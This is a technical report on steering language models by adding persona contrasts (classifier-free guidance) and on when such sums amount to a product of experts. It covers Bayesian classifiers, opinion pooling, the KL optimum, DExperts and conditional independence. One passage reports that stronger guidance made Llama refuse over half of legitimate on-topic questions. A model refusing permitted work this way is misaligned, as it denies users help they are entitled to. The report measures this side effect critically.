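# Combining several persona contrasts as a product of experts

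## One persona contrast and the classifier it implies

A persona contrast is a way of steering a language model while it writes. A program runs the model twice on the same unfinished text, once with an instruction to write as some character and once without it, and takes the difference between the log-probabilities that the two runs give each possible next word. Adding this difference to the model's scores makes the text more like the character's, and multiplying the difference by a larger weight strengthens the effect. A developer can compute several such differences, such as one for a cautious adviser and one for a person of few words, and add them all. Adding log-probabilities multiplies probabilities, so the result is a product of experts, which is several distributions multiplied together, each raised to some power, and rescaled to sum to one. The hope is that the text will fit all the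 personas at once, but whether it does depends on what a single contrast measures.

### Logits, softmax and personas

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it produces a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, the logit z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, because a constant added to all of them cancels. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a complete reply is therefore the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

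The logits depend on all the text before the next token, so a system prompt, which the developer places ahead of the conversation (e.g. "You are a six-year-old child"), shifts the distribution at every later step. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a chosen body of text, produces a similar shift by changing the model's weights. Both methods produce a persona-conditioned distribution p(x|c), the probability of text x under persona c.

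A prompt often shifts the logits toward the intended answer, but slightly too little. *PromptCD* (Bi, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave the model Llama-2-7B-chat a false statement, that the official language of France is English, along with a prompt to answer from the supplied text. Before the prompt, "French" had a logit of 19.27 and "English" 12.21, which is odds of more than a thousand to one. Afterwards the logits were 17.58 and 17.06, or 1.7 to one, so a program that always takes the top token would still print "French". Moving the logits another tenth of the way in the same direction would have changed the answer to "English". Developers put guardrails, content policies and safety rules into system prompts, but models often fail to follow them (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), so developers want a larger shift, especially away from unwanted personas.

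### The contrast as a formula

Call the distribution being steered the base, p(x). The contrast also needs a reference r(x), the distribution to subtract, which may be the base itself, a neutral persona or an opposite one. The persona contrast is then

log p(x|c) − log r(x)

and it is positive for texts that the persona makes more likely than the reference does. Multiply it by a strength w, add it to log p(x), rescale, and the steered distribution is

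q(x) ∝ p(x) · ( p(x|c) / r(x) )^w

In code, this means adding w times the difference between two lists of logits to a third list. Logits differ from log-probabilities by a constant at each step, which softmax removes. Rescaling is easy for a single token because the program can sum over the vocabulary, and practical systems steer one token at a time. Rescaling is much harder for whole texts, and *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) notes that guidance over a full sequence needs additional methods.

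When the base serves as its own reference, w = 0 leaves the base unchanged and w = 1 gives exactly p(x|c). A single contrast at strength one therefore gives the same distribution as an ordinary prompt but takes twice the compute. It becomes useful at other strengths (values above one exaggerate the persona), with a different reference, or when combined with other contrasts. The two distributions can also come from separate models instead of prompts, as in DExperts (2021), which takes the difference between two small fine-tuned models.

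The formula came to language models from image generation, where it is called classifier-free guidance. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, pointed out that image models need special training to produce an unprompted distribution, whereas a language model produces one when it is run without the prompt. In an experiment close to a persona contrast, they used a chatbot's default system prompt as the reference and an edited copy as the persona prompt, which asked, for example, for a sad response. The chatbot, GPT4All-J, wrote one reply with guidance and one without for each of 1,740 random pairings of system prompts and user questions, and volunteers compared the two blind. Guidance worked best at strength 3, where volunteers judged the guided reply better at following the system prompt 75% of the time, with no loss of relevance to the user's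 question. Relevance began to suffer at strength 4. The 611 votes were spread over six strengths, so the peak at 3 is approximate.

### Reading a classifier off the ratio

Bayes' rule gives p(x|c) = P(c|x) · p(x) / P(c). Dividing both sides by p(x) leaves

p(x|c) / p(x) = P(c|x) / P(c)

Two runs of the model supply the left side. The right side is a classifier P(c|x), the probability that persona c is the source of text x, divided by P(c), how common the persona is to begin with. Nobody trained this classifier. By this identity, steering with the base as reference multiplies the base probability of x by P(c|x)^w, up to a constant. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) writes out the same identity in logarithms and credits the idea to Ho and Salimans, who introduced classifier-free guidance for images. Sanchez and colleagues drop P(c) from the formula. This doesn't affect text generation, because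 P(c) is the same for every x, but it matters for checking whether the classifier exists.

For example, someone might ask a model whether a mushroom from the woods is safe to eat. We sort the possible replies by length and by whether they include a warning. We assume that one in five base replies comes from a cautious adviser, so P(c) = 0.2.

| Reply | Base p(x) | Cautious persona p(x\|c) | Ratio | Implied P(c\|x) |
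|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, no warning | 0.64 | 0.16 | 1/4 | 0.05 |
| Long, with warning | 0.16 | 0.64 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Short, no warning | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1/4 | 0.05 |
| Short, with warning | 0.04 | 0.16 | 4 | 0.80 |

Adding the contrast at strength one raises the share of replies with a warning from 20% to 80%. At strength one half, the ratios become 2 and 1/2, and the share is 50%. The share of short replies stays at 20% because the persona in this example doesn't affect length.

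A probability cannot exceed one, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/P(c), which is 5 here. This limit exists because the base already includes the persona's output. If a fifth of all replies come from the cautious adviser, the base probability of any reply is at least a fifth of its probability under that adviser.

If the second column instead comes from a prompt, and the prompted model gives the long reply with a warning a probability of 0.9, the ratio is 5.6 and the implied "probability" of the persona is 1.125. It exceeds 1 because a fifth of 0.9 is 0.18, which is more than the 0.16 that the base gives this reply in total. This can happen because the developer obtains the two distributions by running the model under two different prompts, and the unprompted run need not be a weighted average of the prompted ones.

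Since nobody has measured P(c), one could restore consistency by assuming the persona is a bit rarer. This works for a single step but gets harder after that. After a paragraph written in character, the probability of the persona given the text so far should be close to one. The ceiling on the next token's ratio is then also close to one, so the unprompted model should stay in character. A model that returns to its ordinary assistant manner fails this test whatever the initial value of P(c).

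Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models' stated probabilities are coherent. They asked models for the probabilities of related events, both in separate chats and within one, and looked for sets of bets that would lose money whatever happened. Such bets exist exactly when the stated probabilities break the rules of probability. They also compared the models' updates with exact Bayesian ones. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when updating in context, but did far better when they could reason at length and run code. This improvement does little for a contrast, which uses the next-token probabilities directly. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured pre-trained models from five families and found the larger and more capable ones more coherent. Both studies concern beliefs about propositions, so they apply to distributions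 over replies only by analogy. Still, it seems safer to treat the implied classifier as a score that ranks texts than as a probability.

Even a coherent classifier measures only how strongly a text points to one prompt over another, so any habit that comes with the persona raises the score, whether or not it is wanted. In *SyRuP*, Kim, Kang and Kim (2026) similarly argue that the difference between a system prompt's logits and a neutral prompt's contains no explicit judgement of whether a token satisfies the prompt. They train a small scoring module on pairs of better and worse replies and add its score to the contrast. With both the contrast and the module, Llama-3.1-8B's average mark from an automated judge rose from 3.91 to 4.32 out of 5 on a test of system-prompt following.

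### Opposed prompts and the shared topic

A better reference removes some of those unwanted habits. *Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the logits without a piece of context from the logits with it, and scales the difference by a number λ. In its main formula, λ = 0 is ordinary prompting and λ = −1 removes the context, so λ equals the strength w minus 1. Fifteen people rated how personal the method's film descriptions felt, and the ratings rose with λ (rank correlation 0.67).

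A context such as "I am of low STEM proficiency" carries information about the reader's skill, but it also introduces science and engineering as the topic, which makes every STEM-related text more likely. He et al. replace the empty reference with the opposite statement, "I am of high STEM proficiency". Both statements introduce the same topic, so subtracting one from the other cancels the topic's effect and leaves the difference in proficiency. They make this point about inferring λ from an existing text, but the same subtraction applies to generation.

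Suppose the request is just to talk about something interesting, and consider three candidates for the first word:

| Next word | Base | Low STEM | High STEM | Low ÷ base | Low ÷ high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tensors | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 2 | 1/3 |
| magnets | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 6 | 3 |
| gardens | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1/4 | 1 |

With the base as reference, the contrast for a reader who struggles with science doubles the probability of "tensors" and, at strength one, cuts "gardens" from 80% to 20%. The opposed pair has the effect its author presumably intended, lowering "tensors" to 3%, raising "magnets" to 26% and keeping "gardens" at 71%. The topic cancels completely only because the two prompts raise it equally in this example. If the high-proficiency prompt made science more prominent than the low-proficiency one did, some of the topic's effect would remain after the subtraction,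 with its sign reversed.

In Bayesian terms, the opposed pair gives a different classifier. The ratio p(x|low) / p(x|high) is proportional to P(low|x) / P(high|x), the odds between the two personas, and is no longer capped at 1/P(c). It is also uninformative about texts that neither persona would produce. A nonsense token that is very improbable under one prompt and extremely improbable under the other can get an enormous ratio. Bi and colleagues, who write a positive and a negative prompt for each behaviour they want, guard against this by keeping only tokens with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability under the positive prompt. With this cut-off, their contrast raised the share of adversarial requests handled safely from 41% to 97% for Llama-2-7B-chat, from 18% to 76% for Qwen2.5-7B, and only from 10% to 39% for Mistral-7B.

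A developer has to write the opposite prompt. When He and colleagues applied λ = −3 to the statement "I am weak in STEM", hoping for replies suited to an expert, they got an ordinary textbook account of Newton's second law. They guess that low proficiency in STEM has many opposites, including high proficiency in art, and that plain subtraction gives a result somewhere between them.

### What one contrast achieves in practice

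The broadest test of a single contrast comes from Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*. They wanted models to hold personas that clash with the usual helpful assistant, and their formula is

softmax( z(persona) + α · ( z(persona) − z(default) ) )

where "default" stands for a prompt along the lines of "You are a helpful assistant". Regrouping the terms gives z(default) + (1 + α)(z(persona) − z(default)), so what they call system prompt strength, α, is one less than the strength measured from the default distribution. At α = 0 it is plain prompting. They ran five open-weight models on five benchmarks. The table gives two of the measures: strict accuracy on IFEval, a set of formatting and length rules that a program can check, and the rate at which a model that has orders to stay within one subject still accepts questions on that subject.

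| Model | IFEval strict, α = 0 / 1 / 2 | On-topic questions accepted, α = 0 / 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8 / 65.0 / 60.3 | 53.3 / 36.5 / 25.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9 / 68.0 / 61.0 | 88.8 / 83.8 / 75.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3 / 70.4 / 65.6 | 90.4 / 79.9 / 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 / 80.3 / 76.7 | 98.9 / 72.5 / 43.9 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9 / 81.5 / 73.9 | 80.3 / 66.0 / 61.0 |

At α = 1 every model follows the formatting rules better. Llama gains 8.5 points, and the other four models gain between 1 and 2.5. The mean gain is 3.1 points, well below the 5.2 stated in the paper's text. At α = 2 the other four score lower than with plain prompting, and Llama loses part of its gain.

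The effect is much larger where the persona goes against the model's training. With plain prompting, Qwen-2.5-14B still solved 91% of a set of school problems when told to play a student who is bad at mathematics. That fell to 31.5% at α = 1 and 11% at α = 2. Replies written as a writer of a given age also came closer to the intended reading level, and a one-line persona description shifted the models' stated opinions further than it did with plain prompting.

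The right-hand columns show the main drawback. Off-topic refusals rose, from 18% to 81% for Llama at α = 2, but Llama also refused more than half of the on-topic questions. The paper describes on-topic acceptance as stable, but its figures contradict this. When told to play a *good* student, Llama solved 65.5% of the problems, down from 83.5%. Each token also takes roughly twice the computation. Dong and colleagues recommend starting with α between 0.5 and 1.

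They also tried an explicit opposite on the staying-on-topic task, a prompt for an overly helpful assistant that answers everything whatever its role. The results partly support the argument for opposed pairs. Llama's acceptance of on-topic questions barely moved, from 98.9% to 97.1% at α = 2, while its refusals of plainly off-topic ones rose to 55%. But it refused under 4% of disguised off-topic questions, compared with 30% when the default prompt was the reference. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the opposed pair raised acceptance and lowered refusals, the reverse of what the prompts describe. A purer contrast therefore doesn't always have a stronger effect, and the direction of the effect needs checking on each model.

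All five models are small by current standards, since the method needs access to logits and the experimenters used open weights. The method may also help less with better-trained models. Mu and colleagues found that guidance improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on most of their tests of system-prompt following, but did little or nothing for a version they had already trained on pairs of good and bad replies. Classifier-free guidance has not become standard in running language models, as *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, and the doubled computation is probably one reason.

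## What adding contrasts computes

Adding several contrasts takes only a small change to the formula for one. Persona i has its own distribution pᵢ, reference rᵢ and strength wᵢ, and the program adds every weighted difference to the base logits z₀:

z = z₀ + Σᵢ wᵢ · ( z(pᵢ) − z(rᵢ) )

In terms of probabilities, this is a product:

q(x) ∝ p₀(x) · Πᵢ ( pᵢ(x) / rᵢ(x) )^wᵢ

Here p₀ is the base distribution and Π means multiplying the terms for all the personas. The order of the personas makes no difference. With n personas, each token takes n + 1 runs of the model if all the personas use the base as reference, or 2n + 1 if each has its own reference.

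In the mushroom example, a developer might want an adviser who is both cautious and terse. Suppose the terse persona makes short replies four times as likely as they are under the base, makes long ones a quarter as likely, and has no effect on warnings. Adding both contrasts at strength one, with the base as reference, gives the following result.

| Reply | Base p₀ | Cautious p₁ | Terse p₂ | Both contrasts added |
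|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, no warning | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Long, with warning | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Short, no warning | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Short, with warning | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Short replies with a warning go from 4% to 64%, although neither persona alone raises them above 16%. Halving the strength of the terse contrast lowers short replies from 80% to 50% and leaves warnings at 80%, so each strength controls one trait separately. This separation holds only because neither persona in the example affects the other's trait.

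### Where the exponents go

When the base is the reference for every contrast, its powers can be collected into one term:

q(x) ∝ p₀(x)^(1 − Σw) · Πᵢ pᵢ(x)^wᵢ

Two contrasts at strength one give p₁p₂/p₀, and three give p₁p₂p₃/p₀². If the strengths add up to one, the base p₀ drops out, leaving a weighted geometric mean of the personas. If they add up to more than one, p₀ has a negative exponent, so for given persona probabilities, a text gets more weight the less likely it is under the base.

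The exponents in the formula sum to one whatever the strengths and references, since each contrast contributes +w and −w. So if every distribution involved favours grammatical sentences by the same factor, the formula applies that factor once, however many personas the developer adds. If the personas change nothing, the formula returns the base unchanged.

### Products, averages and mixtures

The plain product p₁p₂ is a different distribution from the one a sum of contrasts gives, although people often describe the sum as "multiplying the personas together". The exponents in the plain product sum to two, so it counts twice everything the personas have in common. If neither persona changed the base, the product would be p₀², which is equivalent to sampling from the base at half the usual temperature and raises the probability of a long reply without a warning from 64% to 89%.

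Two kinds of average are also easy to confuse with a sum of contrasts. The geometric mean, √(p₁p₂), averages the log-probabilities. A mixture, (p₁ + p₂)/2, averages the probabilities, which is equivalent to tossing a coin for each reply to decide which persona writes it. The last column below is for a modified example in which the terse persona's probability for long replies with a warning drops to 0.0001 and the difference goes to short replies with a warning.

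| Combination | Long, no warning | Long, with warning | Short, no warning | Short, with warning | Long, with warning, when the terse persona almost rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of ratios, p₁p₂/p₀ | 4% | 16% | 16% | 64% | 0.04% |
| Plain product, p₁p₂ | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.08% |
| Geometric mean, √(p₁p₂) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Mixture, (p₁ + p₂)/2 | 16% | 34% | 34% | 16% | 32% |

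The base makes a long reply without a warning 16 times as likely as a short one with a warning. The plain product counts those odds twice, which gives 256 to 1, and the two contrasts together favour the short reply with a warning by exactly 256 to 1, so the result is flat. The geometric mean is also flat, because it equals the base with both contrasts at half strength, which is just enough to cancel the base's odds once. The mixture mostly yields replies with only one of the two traits. It can never give a text more probability than the highest any one persona gives it, so it cannot raise short replies with a warning above 16%.

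If one persona gives a text almost no probability, both products nearly rule that text out. The effect is weaker in the geometric mean, where a factor of 400 in one persona's probability becomes a factor of 20, and it is almost absent in the mixture. If the persona's probability is exactly zero, the products and the geometric mean are all zero. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but a program that discards unlikely tokens sets their probabilities to zero.

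In a product of ratios, however, a persona lowers a reply's score only if it gives the reply a lower probability than the reference does. Suppose a reply has a probability of one in a billion under both the reference and the terse persona. The terse ratio is 1, so the terse contrast has no effect on the reply's score. In a plain product, the terse persona would divide that score by a billion. This difference matters for whole texts, because any particular paragraph is extremely improbable under every persona.

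The word-choice example shows further differences between the combinations. Suppose a developer writes for two readers, one who struggles with science and one who excels at it, and adds both contrasts to the base.

| Next word | Base | Low STEM | High STEM | Product of ratios | Plain product | Geometric mean | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tensors | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 49% | 43% | 39% | 40% |
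| magnets | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 49% | 43% | 39% | 40% |
| gardens | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2% | 14% | 22% | 20% |

Each prompt alone leaves "gardens" at 20%, but the product of ratios lowers it to 2%. Both prompts bring up science and the base doesn't, so both contrasts contain the topic and the sum counts it twice. Dividing by the base removes double counting of what the personas share with the base, but not of what they share only with each other.

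### Products of experts

The name comes from machine learning. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) combines simple models to model data with many dimensions, such as images of faces. A face takes about 35 numbers to describe (shape, pose, expression, lighting), and a viewer can usually work out all of them at once. A mixture cannot be sharper than its components, so its components would have to be sharp in all 35 dimensions, yet also broad enough to cover every possible face. In a product, each expert can constrain a few dimensions and stay vague about the rest. Hinton's example for language has one expert for agreement of tenses, another for agreement between subject and verb, and a third for the order of adjectives. A technical report of the same title (Hinton, 2000) explains that an expert may favour data that break the other experts' constraints,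 because the other experts will rule those data out.

Hinton also gives a procedure for sampling from the plain product. Each expert generates an example independently, and the program discards the examples and starts again until they all match. In the mushroom example, the two personas would produce the same kind of reply in about one attempt in ten, and the matches would be spread evenly over the four kinds. To get the product of ratios instead, the program would have to reject more of the matches on common replies. It would keep every match on a short reply with a warning but only one in sixteen on a long reply without one.

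Hinton's argument does not directly support adding personas, even though caution and brevity look like two constraints on the same text. Hinton's experts are trained together, which encourages them to specialize, whereas a language model writing as a terse person also reflects everything else it has learned about language. Hinton notes that separately trained experts need to be raised to a fractional power when they are first combined, which makes the product something like a geometric mean. Dividing by the base model's probabilities is another remedy, and it fits Hinton's formula, which requires only that each factor be positive. A ratio of two probabilities can therefore serve as an expert even though it is not itself a probability distribution.

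The same issue arises in later work on controlled text generation. *Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) introduces its method as a plain product of two distributions, one over well-formed sentences and one over positive sentences. This product would count fluency twice if the positive sentences were themselves well formed. The actual system mostly avoids this problem by adding a fluency score from one model to the score of a sentiment classifier, which estimates whether a sentence is positive without also having to model which sentences people write.

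### Pooling the opinions of experts

Statisticians had used the same formulas to combine the probabilities that several people assign to an event, and had studied them for decades before machine learning researchers adopted them. Genest and Zidek (1986) reviewed an already large literature in *Combining Probability Distributions*. In this field, a mixture is called a linear opinion pool and a weighted geometric mean is called a logarithmic opinion pool. Dietrich and List (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the right pool depends on where the experts' opinions come from.

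If two climate experts have read the same studies and both put the probability of some event at 90%, the group has no reason to be more confident than its members, and both the linear and the logarithmic pool return 90%. If they instead started from a common prior of 50% and each reached 90% from separate evidence, the group has more evidence than either member alone. Each expert has moved the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, so together they should move them to 81:1, or 98.8%. Multiplicative pooling does this by multiplying the n experts' probabilities and dividing by the shared prior n − 1 times. For two experts, this gives p₁p₂/p₀, the same formula as two contrasts at strength one.

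Dividing by the prior avoids counting it twice. If the prior is 90% and neither expert adds any evidence, p₁p₂/p₀ gives 90%, as it should. The plain product gives 98.8% because it counts the prior as two independent findings.

Dietrich and List justify these rules by how a group's opinion should change when new information arrives. They represent the information by its likelihood L in each possible state of the world. If everybody learns L, the group's opinion should change by one factor of L, and logarithmic pooling has this property because its weights sum to one. If only one expert learns L, the group's opinion should still change by one factor of L. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative pooling satisfies this second condition.

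If the base is treated as the prior and each persona as an expert, the analogy explains both numerical examples. In a sum of contrasts, a factor counts once if the base and both personas have it, or if only one persona has it, as with warnings in the mushroom example. A factor that both personas have and the base lacks counts twice, as with the topic of science. Dietrich and List point out that multiplicative pooling loses its justification when the experts' private information is correlated. *Bayesian Group Belief* (2010), by Dietrich alone, derives a more complicated rule for overlapping information. To apply this rule to personas, a developer would need to know what the two prompts have in common, which can't be determined from the sum of their logits.

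The analogy is limited, though, because experts in an opinion pool estimate the same fact, and more evidence brings them closer to it. A developer combines the cautious adviser and the terse speaker to get replies with both traits, and there is no correct reply for the two personas to estimate.

### What the KL theorem proves

A different justification treats the combination as an optimisation problem. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution P is from another, Q:

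D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

One could estimate the divergence D(P‖Q) by drawing texts from P and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each text's probability under P to its probability under Q. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. It isn't symmetric, and D(P‖Q) becomes very large if P often produces texts that are nearly impossible under Q.

Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, look for the next-token distribution P with the smallest weighted sum of divergences from several given distributions Qᵢ. With constant weights wᵢ that sum to W, the proof takes one line of rearrangement:

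Σᵢ wᵢ · D(P‖Qᵢ) = W · D(P‖P*) − W · log Z

P* is the product of the Qᵢ, each raised to the power wᵢ/W, and Z is the constant that rescales it to sum to one. Only the term D(P‖P*) depends on P, and it is smallest when P equals P*, so the best compromise is a weighted average of log-probabilities. The proof requires that no distribution give any token zero probability and that W be positive. If W were negative, P* would maximize the weighted divergence instead of minimizing it. Individual weights may be negative. The full theorem also lets the weights vary from token to token, as long as their sum stays constant.

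For positive weights, the result predates language model arithmetic. In 1997, Heskes's *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools* defined the logarithmic pool as the distribution closest to a set of experts in this sense. Heskes also showed that the pool is never further from the truth than the experts are on average, and that it improves on this average more when the experts disagree more. Heskes set the weights by using data to estimate how far each expert is from the truth. Nobody has such data for a wish like "cautious but brief", so a developer has to set the strengths by trial and error.

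The theorem divides by W, which affects what a formula means. In the notation of Dekoninck and colleagues, a cautious model plus a terse model is the geometric mean of the two, and doubling both weights changes nothing. In the formula for contrasts the weights already sum to one, so it goes through unaltered. Two contrasts at strength one minimise

D(P‖p₁) + D(P‖p₂) − D(P‖p₀)

The result stays close to both personas and gains from being far from the base.

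None of this shows that the text will have both traits. In the mushroom example, the distribution closest on average to the two personas is the geometric mean, which is 0.45 from each (using natural logarithms). It gives short replies with a warning only a quarter of the probability. The product of ratios gives them 64%, but it is 0.83 from each persona, almost twice as far. A distribution concentrated on short replies with a warning has to differ from both personas, because the cautious adviser usually writes at length and the terse speaker usually omits the warning.

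The theorem also holds for any set of distributions, so there is an optimum even when one persona nearly always warns and another nearly never does. That optimum depends on the direction in which one measures divergence. If the sum contains D(Qᵢ‖P) instead of D(P‖Qᵢ), the mixture is optimal. The theorem therefore explains why someone who uses D(P‖Qᵢ) should average log-probabilities. It doesn't establish which measure or weights to use, or whether the developer wants a compromise.

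In an example from the same paper, the sum of two personas produced a compromise rather than a conjunction. Dekoninck and colleagues asked Llama-2-Chat-13b what a UFO is, summing a model prompted to answer as a human and one prompted to answer as an alien. The reply read as mostly human. They point out that a linear combination can hardly raise a token to which one model gives very low probability unless the other's weight is very high, and they propose a union operator that follows whichever model gives the token the higher probability. One reply is weak evidence, but the explanation agrees with the near-veto in the table above.

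### DExperts

The best-known early system to steer a language model with such a product is DExperts, short for decoding-time experts. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, wanted to stop GPT-2 from drifting into toxic language. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and another on about 160,000 that at least half the annotators had. The first copy is the expert, whose logits z⁺ the program adds, and the second is the anti-expert, whose logits z⁻ it subtracts:

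softmax( z + α · ( z⁺ − z⁻ ) )

In this report's terms, this is a single contrast with strength α and an opposite as its reference. Liu and colleagues chose α = 2.0 after looking at the trade-off between toxicity and fluency.

They describe the formula as giving high probability only to tokens that are likely under the base and the expert and unlikely under the anti-expert. The ratio of expert to anti-expert probability doesn't guarantee this alone, because it can be large even for a token that is improbable under both. The program therefore keeps the base model's most likely tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to 0.9. It discards the rest before adding the contrast, so no contrast can bring back a token that is implausible under the base.

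The main test used 10,000 harmless sentence openings. Each system generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each opening, and the Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored them for toxicity. The toxicity figure below is the probability that at least one of the 25 was toxic. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger GPT-2 model, and a lower value usually means the text is more fluent.

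| System | Probability of toxic output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 40.61 |
| Anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.02 |
| Expert and anti-expert | 0.128 | 32.41 |

The expert alone hardly helped. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments mostly teaches a model to write in the style of online comments, and only a small part of the change concerns toxicity. Subtracting an anti-expert trained on the same kind of comments cancels much of that style, just as contrasting two opposed prompts cancels their shared topic. Liu and colleagues trained both models on such comments for this reason. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the expert alone has no equivalent of strength 2, but the gap between 0.464 and 0.128 is too large to dismiss.

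In the anti-expert-only version, the base model takes the expert's place, and the formula becomes softmax( (1 + α)z − αz⁻ ). At α = 2, it cubes the base probability and divides by the square of the anti-expert's. Toxicity still fell substantially, but perplexity doubled and the continuations repeated the same three-word sequences more often. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a less effective contrast. The base model's text doesn't resemble online comments, so the subtraction also pushes the output away from the ordinary features of those comments.

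Small experts also worked: versions with 124 million parameters, steering a base model of 774 million, reduced the probability of toxic output to 0.118, at a perplexity of 38.20. On GPT-3 Ada, the large experts reduced it from 0.515 to 0.111, although Liu and colleagues could access the model only through an interface that showed its 100 most likely tokens. The effect was much smaller in human ratings than in the classifier's scores. Raters picked the steered text as less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than the reverse, and they rated the two equally fluent.

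A second experiment steered sentiment at a strength of 3.2, using an expert trained on about 5,000 positive film reviews and an anti-expert trained on about 5,000 negative ones. DExperts produced positive text 94% of the time from openings that GPT-2 continued positively half the time, and 36% of the time from openings that GPT-2 always continued negatively. On the negative openings, the positive expert alone reached 44%, but it tended to turn every subject into a film review, and its perplexity was 64, compared with 46 for the full system. The negative anti-expert alone reached only 4%. Moving away from negative text evidently doesn't lead reliably to positive text, since a continuation can also be neutral or odd.

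All these experiments used one expert and one anti-expert. Liu and colleagues note in a footnote that the formula would accept several of each, but that they had not explored this. With several, limiting the vocabulary to the base model's most likely tokens could do more harm, because a token that suits several unusual personas at once may be rare in the base model. If the four kinds of mushroom reply were single tokens, the probabilities of the first three would add up to 0.96, and the cut-off at 0.9 would remove the fourth, the short reply with a warning, before either contrast had any effect. After steering, 89% of replies would have one of the two traits, 11% would have neither, and none would have both.

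## When a sum of contrasts means all the personas at once

In the mushroom example, adding the cautious and terse contrasts gave a 64% probability to short replies with a warning. A short argument from Bayes' rule supports reading this as the distribution for an adviser who is both cautious and terse. The argument depends on an assumption about how the two traits are related, and several papers state that assumption incorrectly. The argument also covers only one of the things people mean by "both personas".

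### Three meanings of "both"

Suppose a model has to decline an invitation, and a developer wants the reply to be formal and warm.

Having all the personas at once can mean conditioning on every trait. Suppose a developer collects many ordinary replies from the base model, asks readers to label each one as formal or not and as warm or not, and keeps only those labeled both formal and warm. These replies follow the distribution p(x|formal, warm), the conjunction of the two traits.

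"All the personas at once" can also mean whatever the model writes when given a joint prompt such as "Write formally and warmly". Nothing in its training ensures that it treats "and" as a filter on the replies it would otherwise write.

"Both" can also mean that a judge, a person or a classifier, detects both traits in the finished text. Only the judge's score matters under this definition, so a program that printed the same courteous sentence every time could score very well.

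Image models give a clear example of how these meanings differ. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. Its noise prediction at each step approximates the gradient of a log-probability, so a program can add contrasts between noise predictions much as it adds contrasts between logits. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) did this with an image model called GLIDE. The method produced a dog-shaped cloud from the separate prompts "a dog" and "the sky", while GLIDE produced a dog under the sky from the single prompt "a dog and the sky". Each separate prompt describes the whole picture, and a dog-shaped cloud fits both descriptions. A judge checking for a dog and sky might accept either image.

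For personalities, the evidence on joint prompts comes mostly from questionnaires. *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) prompted models that handle both text and images to adopt two traits at once, and scored them on a personality inventory. With prompts for high extraversion and another trait, the extraversion score was often 4.5, compared with 5.0 for extraversion alone and 3.875 with no personality prompt. Some dilution of this kind also occurs in an exact conjunction, so the lower score doesn't show that a joint prompt departs from one.

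### The derivation

Write a and b for the two traits. The argument that a sum of contrasts gives their conjunction has four premises:

1. One text can have both traits. So far the implied classifier has given the probability that a persona wrote the text. A reply has only one writer, so a and b have to be traits that one writer can combine. If no text ever has both, there is no conjunction, although the formula still returns a distribution.
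2. Each persona's distribution is the base conditioned on the trait. Prompts don't guarantee this, as the implied "probability" of 1.125 showed.
3. Both contrasts have the base as reference and a strength of one.
4. The traits are conditionally independent given the text: P(a,b|x) = P(a|x) · P(b|x). Once a reader has the text, learning that it is formal says nothing more about whether it is warm.

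Bayes' rule for the pair of traits gives

p(x|a,b) ∝ p(x) · P(a,b|x)

Conditional independence splits the last factor in two:

p(x|a,b) ∝ p(x) · P(a|x) · P(b|x)

As with a single contrast, P(a|x) is proportional to p(x|a) / p(x), and likewise for b, so

p(x|a,b) ∝ p(x) · ( p(x|a) / p(x) ) · ( p(x|b) / p(x) ) = p(x|a) · p(x|b) / p(x)

This is the product of ratios from the previous section. Splitting P(a,b|x) is the only step that needs an assumption about how the traits are related. To see what happens when the assumption fails, define

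R(x) = P(a,b|x) / ( P(a|x) · P(b|x) )

R is 1 for a text if the traits are independent given that text, more than 1 if they go together, and less than 1 if they exclude each other. Without the independence assumption, the result is

p(x|a,b) ∝ R(x) · p(x|a) · p(x|b) / p(x)

The sum of contrasts therefore leaves out one term, log R(x). If R has the same value for every text, rescaling removes it and the sum is exact. If R varies, the sum's odds between two texts x and y are off by a factor of R(x)/R(y).

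The reasoning above applies to complete replies. A program that rescales at every token needs the same condition to hold at every step, and traits can be dependent given an unfinished text even if they are independent given the finished one.

### Four ways to decline an invitation

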